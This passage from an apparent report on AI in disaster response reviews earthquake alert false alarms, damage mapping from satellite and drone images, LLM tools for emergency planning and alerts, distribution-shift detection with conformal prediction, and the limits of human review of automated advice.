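False alarms could easily outnumber fires. According to Microsoft, the system processes more than 7 million images a day. If 1 in 100,000 produced a false alarm, there would be 70 false alarms a day, compared with an average of ten real fires, and precision would be about 12%. At two minutes each, one person could check all 80 alerts in under three hours, so human checks would make even this precision workable. Checking would be harder during a lightning storm, when dozens of alerts might arrive together. In OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026), RAND researcher Patrick Roberts warns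 that false alarms can take up a lot of agencies' time and attention.

### Oversight before and after the alert

An agency can assign a trained person to check each wildfire camera alert, and measure how long that person takes and how often that person is wrong. Human oversight of earthquake alerts has to happen before and after the earthquake. Beforehand, people choose the thresholds, test the software and decide which machines will respond automatically.

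ShakeAlert's developers already replay past earthquakes, including large historical ones, before they change the code. These replays test for missed alerts and wrong magnitudes, but not for what happened in December. Testing for that would require feeding the software corrupted data from several stations at once, with no earthquake in the record. Marty also proposes live maps of the network that show which stations are down or slow and how this would delay a warning, so staff could repair weak areas before an earthquake occurs.

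Once a false alert has gone out, staff can cancel it, disconnect faulty stations and find the cause, and outsiders can demand an explanation. A week after the December alert, Mullin, Swalwell and other California members of Congress (2025) asked USGS why several stations had reported shaking and whether it was considering further checks. USGS published the causes 40 days after the alert.

Google took more than two years to publish a detailed account of its failure in Türkiye. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that the delay frustrated her, given how many people had died. Google says its alerts supplement national systems and do not replace them, but many of the 98 countries they now cover have no system of their own. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked whether some governments might decide not to build one because Google already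 provides alerts.

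## Assessing damage and planning the response

After an earthquake, fire or storm, emergency agencies need to find the damaged buildings before they can decide where to send search teams and supplies. Software can map the damage from satellite or drone images, or predict it before any images arrive. Some agencies have also begun to use language models to look up information, plan the response and write to the public.

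### From images to a damage map

Damage mapping usually has four steps:

1. The software finds the buildings in an image taken before the disaster, or takes their outlines from an existing map.
2. It compares images of each building from before and after the disaster. Some systems use only the later image.
3. It assigns each building a damage class, typically no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.
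4. It counts the buildings in each class by street or district, and presents the results as a map or list.

Many researchers train and test their models on xBD, a public dataset of satellite images in which people have outlined and labelled every building. It contains 850,736 buildings in 11,034 pairs of images, according to *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026). Most of the buildings are undamaged, and the differences between damage classes can be subtle. *Building Damage Detection using Satellite Images and Patch-Based Transformer Methods* (2026) notes that a model trained on such data may label nearly every building as undamaged.

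Models are best at identifying buildings that are either undamaged or destroyed. On the xBD dataset, the baseline model in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.95 for undamaged buildings and 0.87 for destroyed ones, but 0.73 for major damage and 0.57 for minor damage. Satellite images show mainly roofs, so a house with a flooded ground floor can look intact. Researchers often report the macro F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, so that good results on the many undamaged buildings don't hide poor results on the rest.

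### Moving a model to a new disaster

These scores come from disasters that also appear in the training data. As with river gauges, dividing the images at random can put neighbouring images in both the training and test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that such overlap can inflate scores, and recommends putting each combination of region and disaster in only one set.

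*BRIGHT* (2025), a worldwide dataset for mapping damage in all weather, shows how much accuracy models lose on a disaster absent from their training data. It scores them by intersection over union (IoU), which for each class is the area that both the model and the labels assign to the class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. Models typically had an average IoU of 48–52% on the standard test, but below 40% on a new disaster. The images, the type of damage and the layout of the cities all differed from those in the training data. Every model improved after training on a small number of labelled examples from the new disaster, so an agency could gain accuracy by having someone label a few buildings first, though this would cause some delay.

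Varied training data also help. In the *MambdaBDA* study, models trained on xBD lost much of their accuracy on floods in Pakistan, Hurricane Ida and the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, but they generally did better than models trained only on the Pakistani floods. *Smart Transfer* (2026) found that, among areas hit by the Turkish earthquake, training on three gave better results than training on fewer. All of these areas are in one country and were hit by the same earthquake, so the study cannot show how well its models would work elsewhere.

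Damage from a type of hazard that is missing from the training data can be even harder to assess. A tornado may destroy one side of a street and spare the other, whereas a flood tends to affect whole blocks. *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer* (2026) found that how much of the surrounding area a model should consider when classifying a building depends on the type of disaster. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability* tests for this problem by training a model on data without tornadoes and then testing it on the tornado in Joplin, Missouri.

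Agencies should be careful when they compare published results on new disasters. Some studies count "destroyed" and "major damage" as one class, which makes the task easier. Others require the model to find the buildings as well as classify their damage, which makes it harder.

### How errors can change priorities

A district total can be useful even if many individual labels are wrong. Suppose that three districts have 1,000 buildings each, and that a model correctly labels 80% of the destroyed buildings. In two districts it also labels 5% of the other buildings as destroyed. The third has an unfamiliar type of roof, and there the share is 20%:

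| District | Buildings destroyed | Other buildings wrongly labelled destroyed | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 30 | 350 |
| Centre | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| South (unfamiliar roofs) | 50 | 190 | 230 |

The totals correctly rank North above Centre, so an agency would be right to send most of its teams to North. But they also rank South above Centre, which has four times as many destroyed buildings as South. An agency can send teams to the wrong place when errors are concentrated in one district, even though errors that are similar everywhere have little effect on the ranking.

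Utkar (2026) reports in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that software can mistake shadows, debris and changes in vegetation for structural damage. Utkar, who writes for Omdena, a company that builds such systems, recommends that local experts review the results before anyone acts on them.

### Drone images after two hurricanes

Agencies have used satellite-based damage mapping in disasters including the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and a tornado in Mississippi the same year. Drone images are much sharper, with each pixel covering 2–5 centimetres, compared with 30–50 for satellite images. But at recent disasters drone teams have collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, more than experts on site can examine.

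In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they believe was the first use of AI to assess damage from drone images during a real disaster response. They trained a neural network on 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters and tested it on 4,092 buildings from four others. The best version had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The test was demanding because it included a wildfire and a tornado outbreak, and the training data contained neither.

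After Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in 2024, the team ran the model on images of 415 buildings. The processing took about 18 minutes in total, and researchers inspected every result before sending it to emergency managers. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*, describe four problems:

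- **Transmission:** Poor connections in the field meant that images typically reached the researchers about a day after collection. Faster software would have made almost no difference. In one case someone carried the images to emergency managers by hand, and the software could not run until the drone teams had left.
- **Resolution:** To save time, the crew at Dekle Beach sent a reduced version of its images, with 25 centimetres per pixel. The researchers judged the model's results invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full images, 82.6% of the labels changed.
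- **Alignment:** The building outlines came from an existing map and did not line up with the Dekle Beach images, so some covered part of a garden or a neighbour's roof. When the researchers corrected the outlines by hand, 39.1% of the labels changed.
- **File format:** The first results were map files that needed specialist software. The emergency centre had one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded, so the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

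Shrinking the images made sense given the bad connection, but it made them very different from the images the model was trained on. A human check caught the problem. The 415 buildings appear to include those at Dekle Beach, because the volume of imagery reported for Helene equals the total from both flights. If so, emergency managers received usable results for fewer than 415 buildings.

The changes in labels show only that two runs of the model disagreed, not how often either run was wrong. Neither study checked the labels against ground inspections, so nobody knows how accurate the model was during the hurricanes.

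Its intended users seemed less worried about accuracy than the researchers were. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how well the model performed. Most wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, 11 said "maybe" and one said no. Manzini told Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions that practitioners "really tolerate errors well". That tolerance is reasonable if they use the results to choose which area to visit first, but it would be dangerous if nobody searched a house because the model had labeled it "no damage".

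### One Concern's earthquake predictions

Responders can receive a prediction of the damage before any drone takes off. One Concern, a Californian company, offered cities a block-by-block map of likely damage within 15 minutes of an earthquake. Such software combines an estimate of the shaking at each site with data on the buildings there, including their age and construction. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reported that the company was advising fire departments on planning for and responding to earthquakes.

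A year later, The New York Times' *A Tech Answer To Disaster Aid Is Falling Short* (2019) reported that experts had found serious shortcomings. T.J. McDonald of Seattle's emergency management office reviewed a simulated earthquake and noticed that a large Costco store was greyed out, with no prediction. The simulation missed many commercial areas because the company had relied mainly on residential census data. It also counted each flat in a tower block as a separate building, which exaggerated the number destroyed, and it showed heavy damage to McDonald's own office, which was built to withstand strong earthquakes.

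One Concern revised the product twice. The revisions added the Costco but dropped the entire University of Washington. The versions also gave very different predictions for the same earthquake, so city staff had to rework nearly finished plans for sheltering residents that they had based on the first version.

The company's accuracy figures were hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Ahmad Wani, repeatedly claimed 85%, while a spokeswoman gave 78%, based on three earthquakes in California and Washington. Both figures were the share of blocks that the program put in the correct damage category. When few blocks need rescuers, that share can be high even if the program misses all of them. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the figure was meaningless without knowing how the company had tested the program and whether it did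 better than a simple predictor such as a building's age.

San Francisco, which had agreed to pay $148,000 for the first two years, ended its contract because of the cost and doubts about the predictions. Seattle kept the service, which an insurance company was paying for. Wani said he had repeatedly asked cities for better building data and that the product was never meant to replace responders' judgement. Eric Holdeman, an emergency management specialist, wrote in *Should We Fear What Technology Can Deliver?* (2019) that the product was essentially untested in a large disaster but could work.

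In September 2020, outside reviewers gave One Concern a more favourable assessment, which the company published on its website. They found that its damage estimates generally agreed well with recorded damage from the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California and the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan, and with another group's simulation of a future Californian earthquake. They traced some of the differences to the building data. However, they based their comments mainly on one meeting with the company and did not examine the Seattle predictions. They urged One Concern to publish some of its work in scholarly journals and to show what its technology could do that existing methods could not.

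McDonald could see the gap at the Costco because it was grey on the map. Missing data are harder to notice when a model replaces them with a low estimate. Utkar reports that in some humanitarian projects, the areas with the least data were among the most vulnerable but sometimes appeared to be at lower risk than they were. Analysts on those projects learned to mark such areas for closer review instead of giving them low priority.

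### Looking up procedures and data

Language models can make existing information easier to find. With retrieval-augmented generation, software answers a question about a shelter procedure by searching the agency's documents for relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the question. The model then needs to rely less on what it learned in training, but the answer will still be wrong if the search returns an old plan or one for another county.

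Many questions need figures from a database instead. For example, an analyst may ask how many hospitals in a county are in areas exposed to flooding. The model has to choose the right tables, write a query that combines them and explain the result. Xiao, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterLex*, tested this with 75 questions about a Texas database of 36 tables. Their own system guides the model with a hand-made map of how concepts such as rainfall, flooding and hospitals relate to each other and to the tables. The table compares it with LightRAG, the best of the four existing systems they tested on this model. Both used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, and the scores are out of 5:

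| What the questions test | Typical error | DisasterLex | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing (17 questions) | Treats a question about saving lives as one about repairs | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Causal links (19) | Leaves out that paved ground increases runoff | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Combining tables (26) | Joins the wrong tables or miscounts | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Missing data (13) | Gives an answer without saying that data are missing | 4.4 | 2.9 |

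DisasterLex's average score ranged from 1.65 to 3.56 across seven language models. With every model, it scored lowest on combining tables and highest on disclosing missing data. Missing data matters because the database uses −999 when a neighbourhood has no social vulnerability score. If three neighbourhoods score 60, 70 and 80 and a fourth has no data, a query that includes the −999 gives an average of about −197. The district would then look like the safest in the state, although its known neighbourhoods average 70. DisasterLex avoids this with a fixed rule that checks for such codes, so its high score in this category doesn't show that the language model would detect them without the rule.

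The comparison also favours DisasterLex because the causal questions check for links in the researchers' own map, and the routing questions use categories that DisasterLex has built in and the existing systems lacked. Most of the language models were small or inexpensive, so a stronger one might do better. Even so, a score of 3 out of 5 on combining tables is too low for an emergency manager to use a count of threatened hospitals without checking it.

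### Summaries and plans

During a disaster, coordination teams receive large numbers of emails, reports and social media posts. Software can extract the location, urgency and type of need from each one, so that staff can read the most relevant first. Utkar says that this saves time, but that informal wording, misinformation and the variety of languages reduce accuracy. Summarizing the messages adds a further risk, because a reader cannot tell from a summary what it has left out.

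Planning tools go further and recommend what to do. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of how people and AI work together in disasters. One system it describes, DisasterResponseGPT, gives a language model response guidelines and a description of the situation. The model produces several plans within seconds, and a person then chooses or revises one.

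A plan that AI produces quickly can still take a long time to check. Domfeh and Dancy cite experiments in which people who saw an incorrect AI prediction disagreed with it 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Even with the extra time, they accepted about a third of the incorrect predictions. A plan for evacuating a town takes much longer to check than a single prediction.

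The review sorts the studies into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Its selection criteria required practical applications or empirical evidence, but several of the works are mainly conceptual, and one, on emergency logistics, gives no performance figures. Domfeh and Dancy conclude that these systems may help responders make faster and better decisions, but the evidence for this is limited.

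*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND, found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management in the United States. About 53% support response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. Most cover only a small part of a task, and one in five needs another product to work.

Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection, which was the main obstacle for the drone team in Florida. Of the companies, 68% do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help, so a county whose software fails at 3 a.m. during a storm may have nobody to call. Jensen and colleagues did not measure how well any product performs, and they say research is still needed on whether language models can effectively support emergency management.

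### Drafting public alerts

Emergency managers may have to write an alert in a few minutes, sometimes for the first time in years. Their alerts can be poor even without AI. In early 2018, when a storm threatened to cause mudslides in Montecito, California, Santa Barbara County told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to be prepared to leave. Most of them should have left at once, and the mudslide killed 23 people.

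Software might help officials write clearer alerts, as in an example reported by the environmental news site Grist. A New Mexico county's alert about flooding on the San Juan River told people to evacuate but did not say who had sent it, where the flooding was or who should go. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster alerts at the University at Albany, had it rewritten by a model from EM1, a start-up that makes software for emergency managers. The new version named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater.

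The model left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates rather than inventing these facts, so someone who knew the answers would have to fill in the blanks. The original said that a local park was open for people, pets and RVs, but the new version left out the RVs. A family deciding whether to leave their motorhome behind might have needed to know that. The example also comes from a favourable source, because EM1 trained its model on Sutton's research.

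About 100 government agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none uses it to automate extreme-weather alerts. Most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI. Experts told Grist that many staff use it anyway, often through personal or free accounts, which makes it hard for agencies to set rules for checking the results.

An incident in autumn 2026 shows why it matters to check a chatbot's output. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to help him get local officials and others to focus on the risk. He published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. A meteorologist noticed the error and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. Myers told Grist that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do",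 but that the graphic was not meteorologically accurate.

An emergency manager can check whether an alert names the right road but may not be able to check a wind forecast, so having a person approve the graphic was not enough in this case. The meteorologist could have prevented the mistake by seeing the graphic before publication, and using a National Weather Service forecast map would have made a new one unnecessary.

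### Asking a chatbot about a flood

People in danger can also ask a chatbot instead of the agency. Hezron Ochiel, a Kenyan communications researcher, tested what chatbots might tell them in Kenya, Mozambique, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. His scenarios, described in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian in November 2026, included water entering a home at night, conflicting evacuation instructions and a phone with a low battery.

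Most of the 36 answers contained useful general advice, such as moving children away from the water and seeking higher ground. The chatbots were weaker at confirming whether there was a current warning for the user's area. Some could not establish who had issued a warning, which places it covered or when it expired. Some answers presented seasonal forecasts or old alerts in ways that a reader could mistake for an active warning, and some gave emergency contacts without enough verification. In the best answers, the chatbot said it could not confirm a current warning and directed the user to an official source.

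A chatbot can learn general flood advice from past documents because that advice changes little from one flood to the next. But a warning may be only minutes old and apply to a single district, so the chatbot has to find it online and check its date and area. It could send a family out into floodwater by repeating an expired evacuation order, or lead them to think they are safe by failing to find a current warning.

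Ochiel calls the study small and exploratory. He did not test the four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity) equally and did not design the study to rank them. The study identifies faults in the chatbots' answers, but his article doesn't report how many of the 36 answers had each fault.

### Evidence from real disasters

Ochiel's scenarios, the DisasterLex questions and EM1's tests all measure the quality of answers, but none shows whether people act on those answers or are safer if they do. Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, reviewed 168 studies of AI in disaster medicine and emergency health care and found that most had tested their systems only on internal data or in simulations. Thirteen had some form of external validation, and only two had followed a system's performance in real time during actual use.

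Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, tried to measure actions directly. Lim's system, Climate RADAR, uses a language model to turn warnings into personal recommendations. In a baseline simulation with ordinary text alerts, only 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes. In a study of 52 people, those who received the system's recommendations reported a mental workload of 41 points, compared with 59 for those who received generic alerts. In a trial with a municipality, duplicate volunteer assignments fell by 26%. These are better measures than text quality, but Lim was evaluating his own system and does not report fewer deaths or injuries in a real disaster.

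Real deployments have produced some evidence about speed. Utkar says a flood-risk model in Bangladesh sometimes brought planning discussions forward by several days. The drone team in Florida expects that processing images in the field could allow decisions at least a day earlier, but it has not yet measured the effect on the response.

An agency could measure whether mapping damage from images speeds up help without withholding help from anyone. If it has more images than it can process at once, and no reason to put one district before another, it could process the districts in random order and compare how soon help reached damaged buildings in those mapped first and those mapped later. Inspectors' reports from the same buildings would show how often the damage labels were right.

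## Recognising when a model is outside the conditions it was built for

At Dekle Beach, the researchers themselves noticed that the images were unlike the model's training data. Software can automate some of this checking, but each kind of check misses some changes in conditions.

### Three ways conditions can change

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) uses the term covariate shift for cases where a model's inputs differ from those in its training data but the outcome still depends on them in the same way. A record flood is an example. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) tested a neural network for river forecasting on the Mississippi flood of 2011, which was not in its training data. When trained on the fullest record, the network could generalise from one major flood to this larger one. When the researchers set aside part of the record for validation, as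 is standard practice, the network severely underestimated the peak.

The relation between inputs and outcome can change, so that the same measurements lead to a different result. After a wildfire, for example, burnt soil may absorb less water, so a storm that once caused a small rise in the river can cause a flood. The model's forecast of the river level is then too low, even though the rainfall is ordinary.

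The instruments change when a sensor drifts or fails, or when engineers replace it. Many process plants use soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity such as concentration between laboratory tests. If a thermometer drifts, the estimate becomes wrong even though the process has not changed. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that collecting new samples, analysing them and retraining the model can take hours or days, during which the wrong estimate can affect alarms and control. It proposes using a language model to read shift logs and maintenance records and judge what kind of change has occurred. The kind of change matters because recalibrating a thermometer will not help if the raw material has changed.

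### What the main tests miss

| Test | Inputs change | Relation changes | Instruments change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Detects | Misses | Misses if the false readings look normal |
| Disagreement between models | Often detects | Misses | Misses if the false readings look normal |
| Physical balance | Misses | Usually misses | Detects if the balance includes the false reading |
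| Recent errors | Detects once outcomes are known | Detects once outcomes are known | Misses if the same instrument measures the outcome |

The T-squared statistic used in plant monitoring is one measure of how far a model's inputs are from the data it was built on. A large distance shows that the inputs are unfamiliar, but not how wrong the model will be. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight classification tasks on supply-chain data as the COVID-19 pandemic began. Each model gave a set of possible answers, and coverage was the share of cases in which the set included the right one. Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the loss of coverage ranged from less than 1% to more than 70% and had almost no correlation with the test results. In the worst cases, the models became more confident while giving wrong answers.

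Disagreement between separately trained models can help reveal unfamiliar inputs, because such models tend to give similar answers on familiar inputs and different ones elsewhere. But models trained on the same history can all be wrong in the same way, as the three AI weather models often were on record-breaking days. After the wildfire, models trained on earlier records would all apply the old relation between rain and flow, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

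A physical balance checks whether the readings are possible. At Texas City, it would have shown that the level gauge was wrong. It gives no warning of an unprecedented flood, because water is conserved even in a record flood. A mass balance also would not reveal that a catalyst is losing its activity, since unreacted material still leaves the reactor.

Of these tests, only tracking recent errors directly measures whether the model is still right. But it requires waiting for the outcome, so it cannot warn of the first failure.

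### Turning past errors into a range

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new forecast. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual method, which works with any model. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

1. Set aside *n* past cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Run the model on each case and record the size of its error.
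3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose *α*, the share of outcomes that the range may miss, and take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. Add this error to each new forecast to get the top of the range, and subtract it to get the bottom.

Suppose a model's errors on the peaks of 19 past floods ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 metres. For a 95% range, the method ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the largest, 0.9 metres. If the model predicts a peak of 5.2 metres for the next flood, the range is 4.3 to 6.1 metres. If that flood is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will be the largest and the peak will fall outside the range.

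With 18 past floods, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, so the method needs the 19th-smallest error, but there are only 18. It then has to give an infinite range, which always contains the true value but is useless. A finite 95% range therefore needs at least 19 past events, a 99% range needs 99, and a 99.9% range needs 999.

Nineteen floods is the minimum. The 95% figure is an average over all the sets of 19 floods that might have occurred, and a set that was unusually easy to predict would make the range too narrow. Pasche and colleagues' formula for this variation gives about a 14% chance that the range will cover less than 90% of future floods.

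Their own method estimates errors larger than any on record by fitting a curve to the largest known ones. They tested it on one-day-ahead forecasts of the river Aare's flow at Bern, using ten years of daily data to set upper limits and the next 38 years to test them. The usual method needs 9,999 days of data, about 27 years, to set a finite 99.99% limit, so with ten years of data its limit was infinite. The new method gave finite limits, and the river exceeded them no more often than intended. But the researchers left out all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift, so the test does not show how reliable the limits would have been after that shift.

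### When new events differ from old ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the new case is as likely as any past one to have the largest error. In a factory, this means assuming that the process is stable and under control, according to *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025). The guarantee can therefore fail just as an accident begins. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that weather violates exchangeability even in ordinary years, because it has seasons and long-term trends and because each day resembles the one before.

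Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, measured the effect on forecasts of power cuts in US counties. They set 90% ranges for the severity of the cuts using data from 2023, when no major hurricane struck the US mainland, and tested them on 2024, when three did. They then repeated the test with a separate correction for each type of hazard:

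| | Coverage in 2024, one correction | Coverage in 2024, correction by hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 86.1% | 88.3% |
| Tropical cyclones | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| Floods | 58.4% | 83.8% |
| Convective storms | 77.7% | 87.5% |

The overall figure was only slightly below 90%, but the ranges missed more than half of the outcomes in tropical cyclones. A utility relying on the overall figure could have requested too few repair crews for a hurricane.

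Separate corrections fixed most of this and widened the average range by only 11% on a logarithmic scale. But the researchers took the type of hazard from reports compiled after each storm. A working system would have to take it from the forecast, which may be feasible for hurricanes because forecasters usually identify them days in advance.

When the team also added the model's training year to the data used to set the ranges, overall coverage fell to 79.1%, because a model's errors are smaller on data it has already learned from. This is a problem where records are short, because any flood kept aside for conformal prediction can't be used for training, and the Mississippi model needed as many training floods as possible.

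*Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026), a study of flash floods in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, found a similar pattern. The researchers used data from 2018 to 2022 to set a 90% coverage target and tested it on the 2023 monsoon season. Coverage was 82.9% overall and 96.3% in places rated low-risk, but only 45.3% in high-risk places and 59.3% in very high-risk ones. The researchers attribute the poor results at least partly to errors in their satellite-based flood records, so the change of season may not be the main cause.

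When inputs change, a model can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. This works only if the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same and some past cases are similar. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) instead assumes that air-quality sensors keep responding to pollution in the same way under the same weather conditions. Its prediction ranges still covered far too few outcomes when the researchers carried them over from spring to autumn or from one year to the next.

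### Adjusting the range after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Their method changes the error level after every outcome:

*a*₂ = *a*₁ + *γ*(*α* − *e*)

Here *a*₁ is the error level used for the latest range, *a*₂ is the next range's level and *α* is the long-run target. The value of *e* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size *γ* sets how quickly the error level adjusts. A miss lowers the error level, which widens the next range, and a success narrows it slightly.

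With a target miss rate of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05. Moving from a 90% range to a 95% one would take 12 misses in a row. A daily forecast could do this in under two weeks, but a system that is updated only after a yearly flood would need 12 years. If the system is also updated on ordinary days, nine accurate forecasts cancel the effect of one missed flood.

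A larger step speeds up learning but makes the ranges erratic. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row would push the error level below zero, and the range would become infinite.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target over time, however the data change. But this share is an average over all forecasts, so a system that misses on 10% of days meets a 10% target even if those days include every flood.

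In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), Asch, Rossellini and colleagues tested a similar method on three weather ensembles from 2022 to 2024. GenCast and AIFS ENS are AI models, while NeuralGCM combines physical equations with machine learning. For five-day forecasts with a 90% target, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days. On days hotter or wetter than the 95th percentile for the place and date, coverage improved but remained below the target, and it improved only marginally for extreme rain.

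The delay before each outcome is known also limits the method. The system can learn from a five-day forecast only after the five days have passed, and the correction then applies to a forecast for another five days ahead. A five-day heatwave would be over before any correction took effect.

Other versions are designed to respond faster. Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026) found in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* that updating the model as well as the range gave a substantially better balance between coverage and width when conditions drifted. However, coverage with one of their fastest methods could deteriorate after abrupt changes, which are common in industrial accidents and flash floods.

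### What to do when a test fires

When a model is outside the conditions it was built for, the system can give a wider forecast range, withhold the forecast, hand the decision to a person, or switch to a simpler method or procedure.

Widening the range keeps the forecast available and can change the decision. In the example of the 19 floods, the top of the range was 6.1 metres, too low to overtop a 6.5-metre levee. If the system doubled the width of the range because the storm was unfamiliar, the top would be 7 metres, and officials would have to consider an evacuation.

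A forecast with a narrow range can still be unreliable. Where flood risk is very high, the Himachal Pradesh study recommends immediate action if the range is narrow but only precautionary monitoring if it is wide. Yet its ranges tended to be narrow in the main very-high-risk valleys, and coverage for the very-high-risk class was only 59.3%. Under the cost-loss rule, a wide range that includes a disaster can also justify more than monitoring.

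Handing the decision to a person works only if there is time, as there may be before a flood but not during an earthquake. The person also needs to know which test triggered the handover, because a faulty gauge and an unprecedented storm call for different responses.

A fallback should not depend on whatever has failed. The evacuation circles at Fukushima met this condition because they did not require an estimate of the radioactive release, but they also did not account for the direction of the plume. *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a flood-forecasting system that uses language models, compares each flood with similar past ones. For a flood larger than any in its records, it falls back on rules that extrapolate from smaller floods. Its developers say this method cannot be fully trusted for such floods, which they regard as an open problem.

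There is little evidence on how well these responses work in practice. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a review of 198 studies, found limited stress-testing and inadequate provision for systems to fail safely or keep working after a fault.

### The cost of abstaining

Severe floods are more likely than ordinary days to look unfamiliar, so a system that abstains from unfamiliar cases will often be silent when people most need a forecast. Suppose that a model makes 10,000 daily forecasts, and 100 of those days have floods. A test for unfamiliar inputs fires on 60 of the flood days and on 2% of the others. The model can warn of 80% of the familiar floods and half of the unfamiliar ones:

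| | Floods | Warnings if the model always answers | Warnings if it abstains when the test fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 32 |

When the model abstains on some days, residents get warnings of about half as many floods as before. But recall rises from 62% to 80% if the developer counts only the days on which the model answers. The system also seems highly dependable because it answers on 97% of days.

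However, the abstentions are informative, because 60 of the 258 (23%) fall on flood days, while only 1% of all days are flood days. By the cost-loss rule, an abstention alone justifies any precaution that costs less than 23% of the loss it would avert, such as putting rescue crews on standby. If the system showed a blank screen when it abstained, a forecaster might think that no flood was expected. It should instead report that conditions are unfamiliar and show the model's forecast marked as unreliable, since that forecast would still have given a correct warning for half of the unfamiliar floods.

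## How well people catch a system's errors

Decision-support systems rely on a person to notice when the advice is wrong. The risk that remains is the chance that the advice is wrong multiplied by the chance that the reviewer accepts it when it is wrong.

Suppose that software advises operators on 1,000 disturbances. The first version is wrong 100 times, and the operators accept 40% of the wrong advice. A better version is wrong only 40 times, but the operators have come to trust it and check it less carefully:

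| | Wrong recommendations | Share accepted | Errors carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Better version, same review | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Better version, weaker review | 40 | 70% | 28 |

The new version would prevent 24 errors if operators reviewed its output as carefully as they reviewed the old version's. Because they review it less carefully, it prevents only 12. If they accepted everything, they would carry out 40 errors, as many as with the old version.

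Reviewers can also reject good advice. If these operators turned down 2% of the new version's 960 correct recommendations, they would lose 19 good decisions while catching only 12 bad ones. Review would then do more harm than good, unless the errors they caught were the more serious ones.

An acceptance rate of 40% is realistic because it lies between the rates for more hurried and less hurried reviewers in the experiments that Domfeh and Dancy cite.

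### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why review tends to weaken as automation improves. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. In a process plant, these are often startups and emergencies.

The operators also get less practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may be no more skilled than a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Their knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often.

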